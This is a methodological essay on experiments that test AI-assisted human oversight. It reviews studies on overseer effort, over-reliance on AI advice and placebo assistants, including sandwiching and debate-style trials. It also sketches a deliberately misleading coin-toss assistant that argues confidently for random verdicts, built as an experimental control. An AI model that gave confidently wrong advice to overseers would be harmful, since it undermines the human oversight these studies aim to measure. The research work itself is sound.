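Agarwal and colleagues ran their own experiment on fact-checking, which is much closer to oversight. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Next to each statement they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, made without web access. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

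In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Their use of outside sources followed a similar pattern. But the AI's confidence was not randomly assigned. Statements that are easy for an AI may also be easy for people, who need less time for easy statements with or without an AI. The researchers found signs of this, though the effect appeared small.

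The second stage gives a cleaner estimate. Each of 2,000 new participants judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it, in random order. The table shows the effects of seeing the AI's probability.

| Per statement | Without the AI's probability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 48 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Participant reported using an outside source | 69% | 63% |
| Participant clicked the search link | 42% | 37% |
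| Correct answers | 68.9% | 72.3% |

Effort fell by roughly a tenth on all three measures, far less than the 40% drop in the first stage, and accuracy rose anyway. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort made little difference to the quality of what people found out for themselves. A larger problem was that people trusted their own conclusions too much. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had copied it.

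Sometimes it makes sense to reduce effort. An overseer who has an hour for 60 sentences should be able to spend less of it on those where a well-calibrated AI is nearly certain. The danger is in the few sentences where the AI is confident but wrong.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance

People with an AI may also stop noticing when they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that the AI would almost certainly get wrong.

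In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without an AI and 6% of the time when they could consult one. In a repeat with prewritten wrong answers instead of a live AI, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and cut correct answers from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped somewhat. When people gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, they declined to answer 8% of the time with the AI, up from 2% without the incentives. Without the AI, they declined 41% of the time. Removing the choice of whether to consult the AI did not change the pattern. When the AI's wrong answer appeared on the screen automatically and no money was at stake, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without the AI.

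Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the advice was wrong. But participants had no way of knowing this, and someone who believes that an AI is usually right has a good reason to answer after reading its advice. The experiments also compare an assistant that offers an answer with no assistant at all, so they don't show whether an assistant that offers no answer would still make people less willing to admit ignorance. A placebo assistant that talked about the film without naming the vehicle would test this.

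Oversight trials should give every overseer a "can't tell" option and record how often it is used. In a trial that forces a choice between "accurate" and "inaccurate", an overseer who knows that she is guessing looks the same as one who is confidently repeating the AI. The difference is important to a company because it can send a sentence marked "can't tell" to someone else.

### How to measure effort

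No instrument measures thought directly, so experimenters need several indirect measures that go wrong in different ways.

Time is the easiest measure to record, but it is easy to misread because overseers with an assistant have more on the screen. Suppose unaided overseers spend 60 seconds on each sentence and assisted ones spend 90, including 50 reading the advice. Total time has risen by half, but time spent on the sentence and its sources has fallen from 60 seconds to 40. Agarwal and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their AI gave only a number. With a longer critique, experimenters could show the sentence and the advice on separate tabs and time each one, though switching between tabs may itself change how people work. They also need a rule for people who step away and leave the screen open. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the longest 5% and shortest 5% of times with less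 extreme values.

Opening a source is better evidence of checking than time spent, but it is hard to record every source people open. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, people reported using an outside source for 64% of statements but clicked the search link provided for only 36%. Either they did much of their searching in other windows or they exaggerated. A browser built into the task would record every page they opened in it. The records should distinguish pages the assistant cited from pages overseers found themselves, because opening a cited page tests the assistant's evidence but not whether it missed something.

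To learn what overseers were thinking about, the experimenters could ask for a one-sentence reason after the final verdict. Assessors who don't know which group the reason came from could then mark whether it cites evidence and whether that evidence appeared in the advice. The length of a reason is a poor measure of thought because anyone can paste text. Writing reasons is also a form of reflection, and people who expect to justify themselves may work differently from the start. It is therefore safer to ask overseers to explain their verdicts on only a few sentences, late in the session and without warning.

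A surprise memory test at the end can show how closely people read. For example, researchers could ask whether the sentence said the Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure until 1929 or until 1931. Someone who copied the assistant's verdict probably won't remember. But a good assistant draws attention to the date, which would make it easier to remember even for someone who checked nothing, so the test should also cover details the advice never mentioned. If the assisted group remembers the date better than the unassisted group but the rest of the sentence worse, the assistant has probably narrowed people's attention.

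The experimenters should break down each measure by whether the advice was right or wrong. If overseers spend 40 seconds instead of 60 on sentences where the assistant is right, they may just be working efficiently, but where it is wrong, they have less time to find the mistake. Adjusting the accuracy comparison for any of these measures would bring back post-treatment bias.

### When each person works with and without help

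Many experimenters would like every overseer to work both with and without an assistant, because comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill. This assumes that working with an assistant doesn't affect how people work after it is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 12 problems the AI was removed without warning, and everyone did three more alone.

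People who previously had access to the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could meet that threshold by asking it for the answers. This rule and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 41 of the 163 in the control group. The control group lost far more of its weakest members, which made the AI look more harmful than it was.

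In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues decided whom to exclude using a test taken before anyone had the AI. The gap shrank, with the AI group getting 71% of problems right against 77% for the other group. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but this could easily be chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the AI got 76% right against 89% for the other group, and skipped 8% against 1%.

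Lower scores could reflect less practice rather than less effort, because the control group had practised for the whole session, while most people with the AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. Skipping is a more direct measure of effort, because people could type any answer without penalty, but the evidence that skipping increases is weaker. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so overseers with more at stake might give up less easily.

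When the same people work with and without the assistant, a drop in effort after losing it can exaggerate its benefit, whatever the cause of the drop. Suppose overseers score 60% alone and 70% with the assistant. Half of them start with the assistant, and losing it lowers their later unaided score to 54%. The average unaided score is then 57%, so the assistant appears to add 13 points instead of 10. Randomising the order balances the effects of practice and tiredness, but it doesn't remove this bias, because only people who have already had the assistant can miss it. Switching between the two conditions from one sentence to the next would increase the bias, since almost every unaided judgement would follow an assisted one.

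The bias can also make the experiment understate the total effect. An assistant that shows its sources may teach overseers where to look, and they will then do better without it than they would have before using it.

The remedy is to compare only the first block of each person's work, before anything can carry over. In the example this gives 70% with the assistant against 60% without it, which is correct. Agarwal and colleagues made this check, and their conclusions held. This comparison is less precise, because it is between different people and discards everything after the first block. Comparing the unaided scores of people who started without the assistant and people who started with it, here 60% and 54%, estimates the carry-over directly, though a small experiment may not detect it.

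If overseers will sometimes have to work without the assistant, the carry-over is worth measuring for its own sake. The simplest way is to keep each person in one group for the main part of the session and then have everyone, including those who never had an assistant, judge a final set of sentences without one.

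## Building an assistant with bad or empty content

A placebo assistant should match the real one in everything except the information in its advice. The control procedures described in *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) likewise withhold only the component under test. Experimenters have replaced the advice with noise, shown advice written for another item, removed one ingredient of the advice, or made it wrong. These methods are not interchangeable, because some leave useful information in place and others mislead people.

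### Noise in place of advice

A heat map colours the parts of an image that mattered most to an AI's decision. Two experiments gave some people a map of noise, which revealed nothing about the AI, and the results seem to conflict on what effect it had.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, recruited 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some guessed alone, and others saw an estimate from an AI that was about as good at the task as people. Three more groups each saw the same estimate with a different kind of heat map. The faithful map showed what the AI had relied on, mainly the area around the eyes and lines on the face. The spurious map came from a second model, which the researchers trained on photographs whose backgrounds gave away the age. For the random map, they picked a point near the edge of the photograph and scattered blobs of colour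 around it.

| What people saw | Average error in years (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) |
| Photograph and AI estimate | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) |
| The same with a faithful map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) |
| The same with a spurious map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) |
| The same with a random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) |

The AI's estimate helped, but none of the maps made a significant difference. People still found the random maps fairly understandable and reasonable as explanations, rating them 4.71 out of 7, compared with 5.37 for the faithful ones.

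The evidence that random maps are as good as faithful ones is weaker than it sounds. The errors are in the expected order, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the true gap between faithful and random maps between about zero and 1.5 years. The upper end is nearly as large as the benefit of the AI's estimate itself, which reduced people's error by only 1.6 years. Showing that two versions are equally good requires an equivalence test, not just a non-significant difference.

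Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, instead asked 1,150 people to predict how an AI would classify images. Participants studied five images with the AI's classifications, then predicted its classifications of seven new ones, and did this three times. Some groups saw heat maps while they studied, but nobody saw any during the tests. One group's maps marked the parts of each image that tend to catch the eye, and the researchers made these maps without using the AI. They included this group to check whether just having a map makes people more engaged.

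| What the AI had to tell apart | No map | Uninformative map | Best of six real kinds of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But the uninformative map lowered scores in only two of the three tasks, by 3 or 4 points, and groups of about 30 people giving 21 answers each can easily differ by that much by chance. The firmer result is that the uninformative map showed no sign of an engagement benefit, while a real map raised scores on the husky and wolf task by about 20 points.

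The two experiments differ in what people needed the map for. People guessing ages already had the AI's estimate on the screen, and they could ignore the map without losing anything, because a coloured wrinkle doesn't reveal whether someone is 43 or 51. This fits *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation. In the husky task, the AI was relying on the background of snow or grass, and the maps gave people their best chance of noticing this. A map of eye-catching areas probably drew their attention to the animal instead.

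Noise is therefore a poor test on a task where even good advice can't help, because replacing the advice with noise takes away no benefit. Noise can also do harm if people assume it shows them where to look. If a tool highlights random words in the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, an overseer who studies "tallest structure" may pay less attention to the date, where the mistake is.

### Advice written for another item

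Shuffling the advice between items avoids some of these problems. Every text in the placebo group is real advice, so its length, tone and vocabulary match the real assistant's exactly.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) shuffled explanations of forecasts. A small statistical model predicted a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. Judges had to say whether each prediction was off by less than 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30% or more than 30%. They all saw the prediction, the data behind it, how much each input contributed and how accurate the model usually was. Some also read an explanation of that prediction, and others an explanation of a different week's prediction.

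| Explanation | Correct judgements | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Shuffled | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose significantly with real explanations, and the rise with shuffled ones just missed significance (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues infer that text raises confidence regardless of its content.

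The content had little chance to help in this experiment. The real explanations mostly restated in words figures the judges could already see. The judges also did badly at the task. Since 29 of the 60 predictions were off by 5 to 15%, someone who always gave that answer would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than any of the three groups.

The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. Using models as judges can test whether a text contains usable information, but not how long a tired overseer will keep reading it or whether having an assistant makes her try harder. It therefore can't measure most of the engagement effect. The 600 judgements also provide little evidence about how readers differ, because they came from only two models going over the same 60 predictions. Lukassen and colleagues describe the results as analogues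 of human behaviour and suspect that fluent text would sway people even more, but they leave that to a study with human readers.

Human overseers would also notice some swaps immediately, such as advice about the Chrysler Building under a sentence about penicillin. Experimenters could swap advice only between similar sentences, but then the swapped advice may contain the answer. For example, advice written for a sentence about the Chrysler Building's record height in 1930 would expose the error in the Eiffel Tower sentence. Experimenters would have to check such swaps by hand.

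Shuffled verdicts can also be right often by chance when most sentences are accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 sentences are accurate and the assistant marks 80 as accurate. After shuffling, its verdicts will still be right on about 68 sentences (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), and overseers can learn from them that most sentences are accurate. With 50 sentences of each kind, the shuffled verdicts would be right only half the time.

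### Explanations that explain nothing

Experimenters can also write empty text from scratch. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they wanted to copy only five pages, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when they said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". Langer called such empty reasons "placebic" information.

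Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones that described how the app calculated calories and how certain it was, and ten got placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

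On a five-point scale, median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 with no explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other trust questions, the placebic and real groups had the same median. Four people in each of those groups chose the salad, and nobody did in the group without explanations.

With ten people in each group, a difference of four against none could be chance (p ≈ 0.09). The placebic text also included a promise that users would get the best result if they followed the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the promise is advice, and all four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Eiband and colleagues suggest using placebic explanations as a baseline, which is a good idea if someone checks them for claims like this.

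The study measured trust and choices but not accuracy. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) also measured accuracy in *Beyond Satisfaction*. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each one. A third also got explanations of how the answer depended on things like lifespan and marriage, and another third got explanations that added no information. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

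People who had read the useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read the empty ones, although both groups were equally satisfied. Errors were slightly larger with empty explanations than with none, but the difference wasn't significant. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study of chess puzzles by the same researchers, also found that useful explanations led to better scores than empty ones without a significant difference in satisfaction. These results suggest that people will accept empty text, which is encouraging for anyone building a placebo. They also mean that asking overseers whether they liked the advice won't show whether it had any content.

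### Removing one ingredient

A conversation has no fixed text to shuffle or rewrite, but the experimenter can instead tell the assistant to leave something out. Costello and colleagues did this with 1,297 people and eight versions of the dialogue in *Just the facts*, a follow-up to their work on conspiracy theories.

Most of the changes made little difference. The AI still reduced belief in the theories when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

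That version is close to a placebo assistant. Participants still discussed their own theory with a fluent AI that tried to change their minds, so unlike the control group in the earlier experiment, they had a reason to reconsider it. If reflection and attention had caused most of the drop in belief, some of the drop should have remained without the evidence.

With about 160 people in each group, a null result can't rule out a small effect. An AI barred from using evidence also has to fill its turns with something else, such as appeals to feelings or repetition, which could put people off. The paper supports its interpretation with an analysis of the AI's tactics, in which only those based on reasoning helped to explain the change in belief. But the experimenters didn't randomly assign tactics within each conversation, so the comparison between groups is the better evidence.

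Removing the conversation while keeping the facts tests the opposite possibility. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. A five-turn dialogue reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control participants, who had either chatted about something irrelevant or read a fact sheet. Reading facts therefore seems to reduce these beliefs less than a dialogue does. But a fact sheet lacks both the exchange itself and answers fitted to each reader's own reasons, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

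An assistant for overseers usually gives a verdict as well as evidence. If experimenters removed only the evidence, overseers could still copy the verdict, and the experiment would measure what evidence adds for people who already have a verdict. A full placebo therefore has to leave out both the verdict and the evidence.

### Making the advice wrong

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, gave people incorrect explanations for correct answers. Their 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o generated the classifications and explanations, and the researchers used only the correct classifications. The incorrect explanations described features of the other styles but mentioned things visible in the photograph, so participants would not spot the errors just by glancing at it.

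| Help | Buildings classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8% |
| Correct classification | 87.9% |
| Correct classification and correct explanation | 92.5% |
| Correct classification and wrong explanation | 86.0% |

People with wrong explanations beat people with no AI by 25 points, but they also had the correct classification on the screen, and anyone who copied it every time would have scored 100%. The 25-point gap therefore doesn't show that even bad explanations make people look harder at the buildings. Compared with the classification alone, correct explanations raised scores by 4.6 points and wrong ones lowered them by 1.9. The 1.9-point drop could be due to chance, but the 6.5-point gap between correct and wrong explanations was significant.

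Some of the benefit remained after the AI was removed. On six more buildings without help, people who had seen wrong explanations got 63% right, compared with 51% for people who had never had the AI. The first group had probably learned from the correct labels, so an assistant can teach people something even when all its explanations are wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues classify an explanation's faults as failing to support its verdict, containing factual errors, or referring to things that aren't in the item. Their own explanations had the first two faults but not the third. An experimenter who writes only "bad explanation" in the plan could end up with any mixture of the three.

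Language models also tend to put true information into advice that is supposed to be baseless. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to explain why a song would come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, and its first drafts often drew on real knowledge that could support a prediction. The researchers therefore picked a random line of the lyrics and told ChatGPT to write as if that line had decided the song's placing. They also fixed the predictions so that the supposed AI was right about exactly half of the songs.

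The 80 participants chose first and then saw the AI's predictions, either alone or with these explanations. When the AI disagreed with them, both groups switched to its answer only about 8% of the time. Slightly fewer people ever switched in the group that saw explanations (7 out of 40, compared with 10 out of 40). That group reported slightly more trust in the AI, although only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

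Predictions that are right half the time carry no information in a two-way choice, but following them can lower an overseer's accuracy. An overseer who judges 60% of sentences correctly without help, but adopts a coin-toss verdict on every fifth one, will drop to 58% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50). Using such an assistant as a placebo would exaggerate the value of good advice by 2 points, so a placebo that gives no verdict is better.

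Truthful explanations can also mislead. In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues fed the electricity model false readings, and the explanations accurately described how it had used them. The judges recognised these predictions as unreliable 30% of the time without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations did no harm on normal predictions, so an average over all the items would have hidden most of the harm.

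### From the ingredient to the transcript

Before writing a prompt, experimenters should specify which part of the assistance they want to test, because "quality" is too vague. For the tower sentence, it might be the verdict, the confidence score, a hint about which clause to check, or facts that bear on whether the sentence is true. Everything else should stay the same in both versions.

To remove the useful content from a placebo assistant's replies, it is safer to withhold information from the assistant than to tell it not to share it. A model that has the whole sentence and a web search can reveal the answer when an overseer asks directly. Researchers could instead give the placebo model only the topic, such as "the history of tall buildings", and no search tool. It could still produce facts about the Chrysler Building from its training, so a filter should block replies that contain names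 and dates. For the tower sentence, the model might write that height records depend on what counts as a structure and that reliable sources sometimes differ. Such remarks are safe only if they appear equally often for accurate and inaccurate sentences, because otherwise overseers could learn to read them as a warning.

The two versions then need to match. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on making distant policy risks feel closer, is an example of close matching. Participants wrote a story with an AI. The placebo group used the same interface for the same six or seven minutes but wrote about an unrelated event, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The researchers chose between the two events at random, which reduces the risk that one odd topic will affect the result. An oversight experiment could use several styles of placebo text for the same reason.

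Length is easy to control with a limit, such as 200 words (Lukassen and colleagues) or three sentences (Spitzer and colleagues). Delay is easier to overlook. A live assistant may take ten seconds to reply while stored text appears at once, so experimenters should delay the stored text by the same amount. The two versions should also be worded with equal confidence, because overseers may skip a panel full of "perhaps" and "possibly". Experimenters have to ask people separately whether they expect as much from the placebo as from the real assistant.

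Before anyone takes part, the experimenters should test the advice by itself. They can give one set of readers the sentences alone and another set the sentences with the placebo text. If the second set gives more correct verdicts, the text may contain information, though human readers may also improve because the text makes them think again. Language models are useful readers here because they are cheap to run and the test is only meant to check what the text contains. A weaker model may be better than a strong one, which would already know the correct verdict on most of the sentences.

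As a second check, readers see the placebo text without the sentence and guess the verdict. With half the sentences accurate, they should be right about half the time. For 200 sentences, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the check will catch a large leak but could miss a small one.

After the experiment, someone has to score the advice participants saw, because overseers in a chat ask different questions and get different advice. Raters who don't know which group a transcript came from can mark whether the assistant gave a verdict, whether the verdict was right and whether the assistant stated a fact that settles the matter. Without this step, experimenters can't tell whether the assistant did what they told it to do.

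### A prompt that leaves the facts in place

Suppose a researcher wants a bad assistant for 100 sentences, half of them inaccurate. For each sentence, the prompt tosses a coin and tells a capable model to argue for whichever verdict comes up and to sound certain. The coin picks "accurate" for the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the model writes:

"The Eiffel Tower became the world's tallest structure in 1889. The Chrysler Building reached 319 metres in 1930, but only counting its spire. The Empire State Building, which opened in 1931, was taller than both. The sentence is accurate."

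The verdict is wrong, but everything before it is true. The second sentence even contains the fact the overseer needs, because a model that has to defend a weak case often mentions the main objection in order to dismiss it. The noisy forecasting assistant, which had to give a number with every forecast, probably left information in its advice similarly.

The invented results below show how much depends on what the researcher scores.

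| Measure | Good assistant | Coin-toss assistant | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right | 85% | 50% | No verdict |
| Statements that are true | 96% | 85% | 97% |
| Inaccurate sentences where the advice contains the fact that exposes the error | 90% | 80% | 0% |

The coin-toss assistant's verdicts are worthless, but it is almost as informative as the good assistant by the measure in the last row. The share of true statements doesn't show how informative an assistant is, since the placebo has the highest share and its remarks, though true, don't matter.

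Suppose overseers with the placebo judge 66 sentences correctly and miss 20 of the inaccurate ones. The coin-toss assistant supplies the crucial fact for 16 of those 20, and overseers use it to get 5 of them right. Its arguments for wrong verdicts mislead them on 3 other sentences, which leaves them with 68 right. If overseers with the good assistant get 70 right, the researcher will find a difference of 2 points between the good and coin-toss assistants, half of the 4 points that the good assistant's content adds over the placebo.

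To get a placebo, the researcher has to remove the crucial fact without putting a false one in its place. Prompting the assistant to falsify the fact, for instance by dating the Chrysler Building to 1932, would also remove the information, but it would make the assistant misleading.

### Several levels of quality

An experiment that compares one good assistant with one bad one gives a single difference, and its size depends on how bad the bad one is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four levels of correctness instead. Its 200 participants saw line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A coloured band marked the part of each graph that had supposedly determined its class, and this band overlapped the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and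 then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Because the researchers had invented both the graphs and the AI, they knew exactly how correct each explanation was, and participants could not rely on general knowledge.

Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Accuracy was no lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. If the experiment had tested only the two lowest levels, correctness would have seemed not to matter. Testing only the highest and lowest levels would have revealed an effect, but not that the full drop in accuracy had already occurred at 70%.

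Poorer explanations lowered the average by reducing the number of people who could predict the AI well, rather than by making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. Averages also hide this pattern, so it is worth publishing the spread of individual scores at each level.

In an oversight experiment, the levels could be the share of inaccurate sentences for which the advice contains the fact that exposes the error. Suppose overseers score 67.3% when the share is 30%, 68.7% when it is 60% and 70% when it is 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 66% at a share of zero, so a placebo group should score 66%. If it scores only 62%, something other than the missing facts may have lowered its score, most likely boredom. But a threshold like the one Baer and colleagues found could also cause a sudden drop, so the experimenters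 would need to check whether the placebo group had stopped reading.

Quality levels work best when overseers can't tell which level they have been given. People who get useful advice on only three sentences in ten may lose interest in the other seven. Varying the quality from sentence to sentence within each session gives everyone the same overall impression of the assistant, although a bad experience with one sentence can still affect how they treat the next.

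### Signs of a failed placebo

A placebo can fail because information leaks into it or because people stop taking it seriously. A pilot study with a few dozen overseers should reveal most of these signs:

- Readers, human or AI, can guess the right verdict from the placebo text more often than chance allows.
- The text under inaccurate sentences differs from the text under accurate ones, for example by being longer or more hesitant.
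- Transcripts contain the crucial fact, usually after an overseer has asked for it directly.
- Overseers open the panel less often or close it sooner as the session goes on, while those with the real assistant keep using it.
- Comments at the end describe the advice as repetitive or beside the point.
- The placebo group scores lower than the group with no help.

A low score is the hardest sign to interpret. Reading an assistant's text takes time and attention, which may lower scores unless the advice is good enough to compensate. In that case, the placebo is measuring a real part of the engagement effect. But the text may also be directing overseers to the wrong part of the sentence, as the uninformative maps may have done with the huskies. Asking overseers what they looked at would help to distinguish these explanations.

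If experimenters discover a leak only after the main experiment, they should keep every participant in the analysis to avoid post-treatment bias, and publish the size of the leak. For example, if a quarter of the placebo group received facts that raised their scores by 4 points, the group's average would rise by 1 point, and the measured content effect would be 3 points instead of 4.

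## What studies of AI-assisted oversight have isolated

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could get better answers from an unreliable chatbot by questioning it than it gave when asked once. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts do. Participants are therefore in the position of overseers whose AI knows things they don't, while the experimenters can still mark the answers.

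One task used exam questions, from high-school to professional level. The other used questions about a roughly 5,000-word story and gave people five minutes, not enough time to read it. Every question had four possible answers. Participants could ask the model anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
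| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

In the passive control condition, the same people answered a different set of 100 questions on the same screen, without the model or web search. People with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, so they can't simply have copied all its answers. The comparison rules out little else, so time, effort, reconsideration and the belief in being helped could all have contributed to the gain over working alone.

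Two features of the design may also have inflated that gain. Everyone finished the assisted questions before starting the unaided ones, and people may try less hard once they lose an AI, as Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest. Bowman and colleagues point out that practice would have reduced the gain by raising the unaided scores, especially as participants saw the correct answer after every question. The researchers also dropped one of the five participants on each task, leaving eight people in the results, because the two they dropped scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. Sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model, but removing those who don't need help makes it harder to see where help fails.

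### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Bowman and colleagues' participants reported careful habits, such as asking for definitions before an answer and distrusting the model's arithmetic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and suggest that participants may have used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.52 messages before a right answer and 5.60 before a wrong one (p = 0.013), and they were most accurate when they sent none.

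The paper's extended version, *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports a wider gap in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model (3.61 messages against 5.80). Neither dataset showed a difference on the story questions.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the exam result. Someone who knows the answers to 43 questions out of 100 and guesses the other 57 will get about 57 right, like the people who worked alone. If they copy the model on those 57, and it is right on 57.2% of them, they will get about 76 right, close to the 75.4% scored by people with the model. The close match is partly luck, since people and models probably find some of the same questions hard, and people don't always know what they know.

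For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, less than the 76.8% that people achieved, so something else probably helped. Participants described asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looking it up in the story, which means they were both using the model's information and checking it.

The distinction matters because a person who copies the model's answers only on questions they can't answer themselves adds nothing once the model knows everything they know. If the model were also right on the 43 questions, the person and the model together would do no better than the model alone.

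But hard questions produce both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the message counts don't show that conversation harms accuracy. In an invented example, people send 3 messages on each easy question and get 90% right, and send 7 on each hard one and get 60% right. Without the chatbot they would have got 85% and 45% right, so it helps with both kinds. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, people still send more messages on average before wrong answers (6.2) than before right ones (4.6).

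For the same reason, the counts are only weak evidence that people deferred. Someone who expertly cross-examined the model on every hard question would produce similar counts. To measure the effect of conversation, experimenters would have to randomly assign each person a message limit.

### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people would know too little for the strategy to work. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model's direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Before chatting, half also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

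People got 55% right alone and 71% after chatting, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by copying the model's direct answers. Those who had read the arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments.

Because people recorded a first answer, the 16-point gain can't come from what they already knew well enough to answer with. It may still include the benefit of answering twice, since nobody got a second try without the chatbot. The comparison between the two halves is better controlled, since both had the same chatbot and the same reasons to expect help. But the arguments also brought extra reading and a reason to consider the other answer, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of the information in the arguments.

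When the model's direct answer was wrong, people who had read the arguments did significantly better than those who hadn't, although this result was exploratory. They also moved less towards the model's answer on average. Someone who started undecided would typically have ended about 74% sure of that answer after reading the arguments, compared with 83% without reading them. If the arguments had only made people more suspicious of the model, those who read them should have done worse when the model was right, but Recchia and colleagues found no such loss.

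Even so, participants were right on only 72 of the 192 questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, fewer than the roughly 96 expected from tossing a coin. The researchers read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model had argued for the correct answer this time. In 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. Oversight needs this kind of checking, but it would catch fewer errors if later models contradicted themselves less often.

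The experiment also varied a financial incentive, which made no significant difference. Half of the participants knew they could earn £6 extra if an AI that imitated their questioning became more accurate. This rewarded effort so indirectly that the result is weak evidence about whether trying harder would have helped.

### Research that made wrong answers look better

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions in the same four fields over several weeks. Participants gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and revised their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their probability again. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also saw a list of six things GPT-4 suggested looking up to check its answer, such as the meaning of a particular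 Lojban word.

The control group therefore had an AI too. Both groups saw the same answer and had about the same time for research, so the comparison isolates what the suggestions added. The suggestions had no measurable effect. The group that had them got 73% of answers right, and the group that didn't got 74% (p = 0.19). Based on the published figures, the effect was roughly between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 1.

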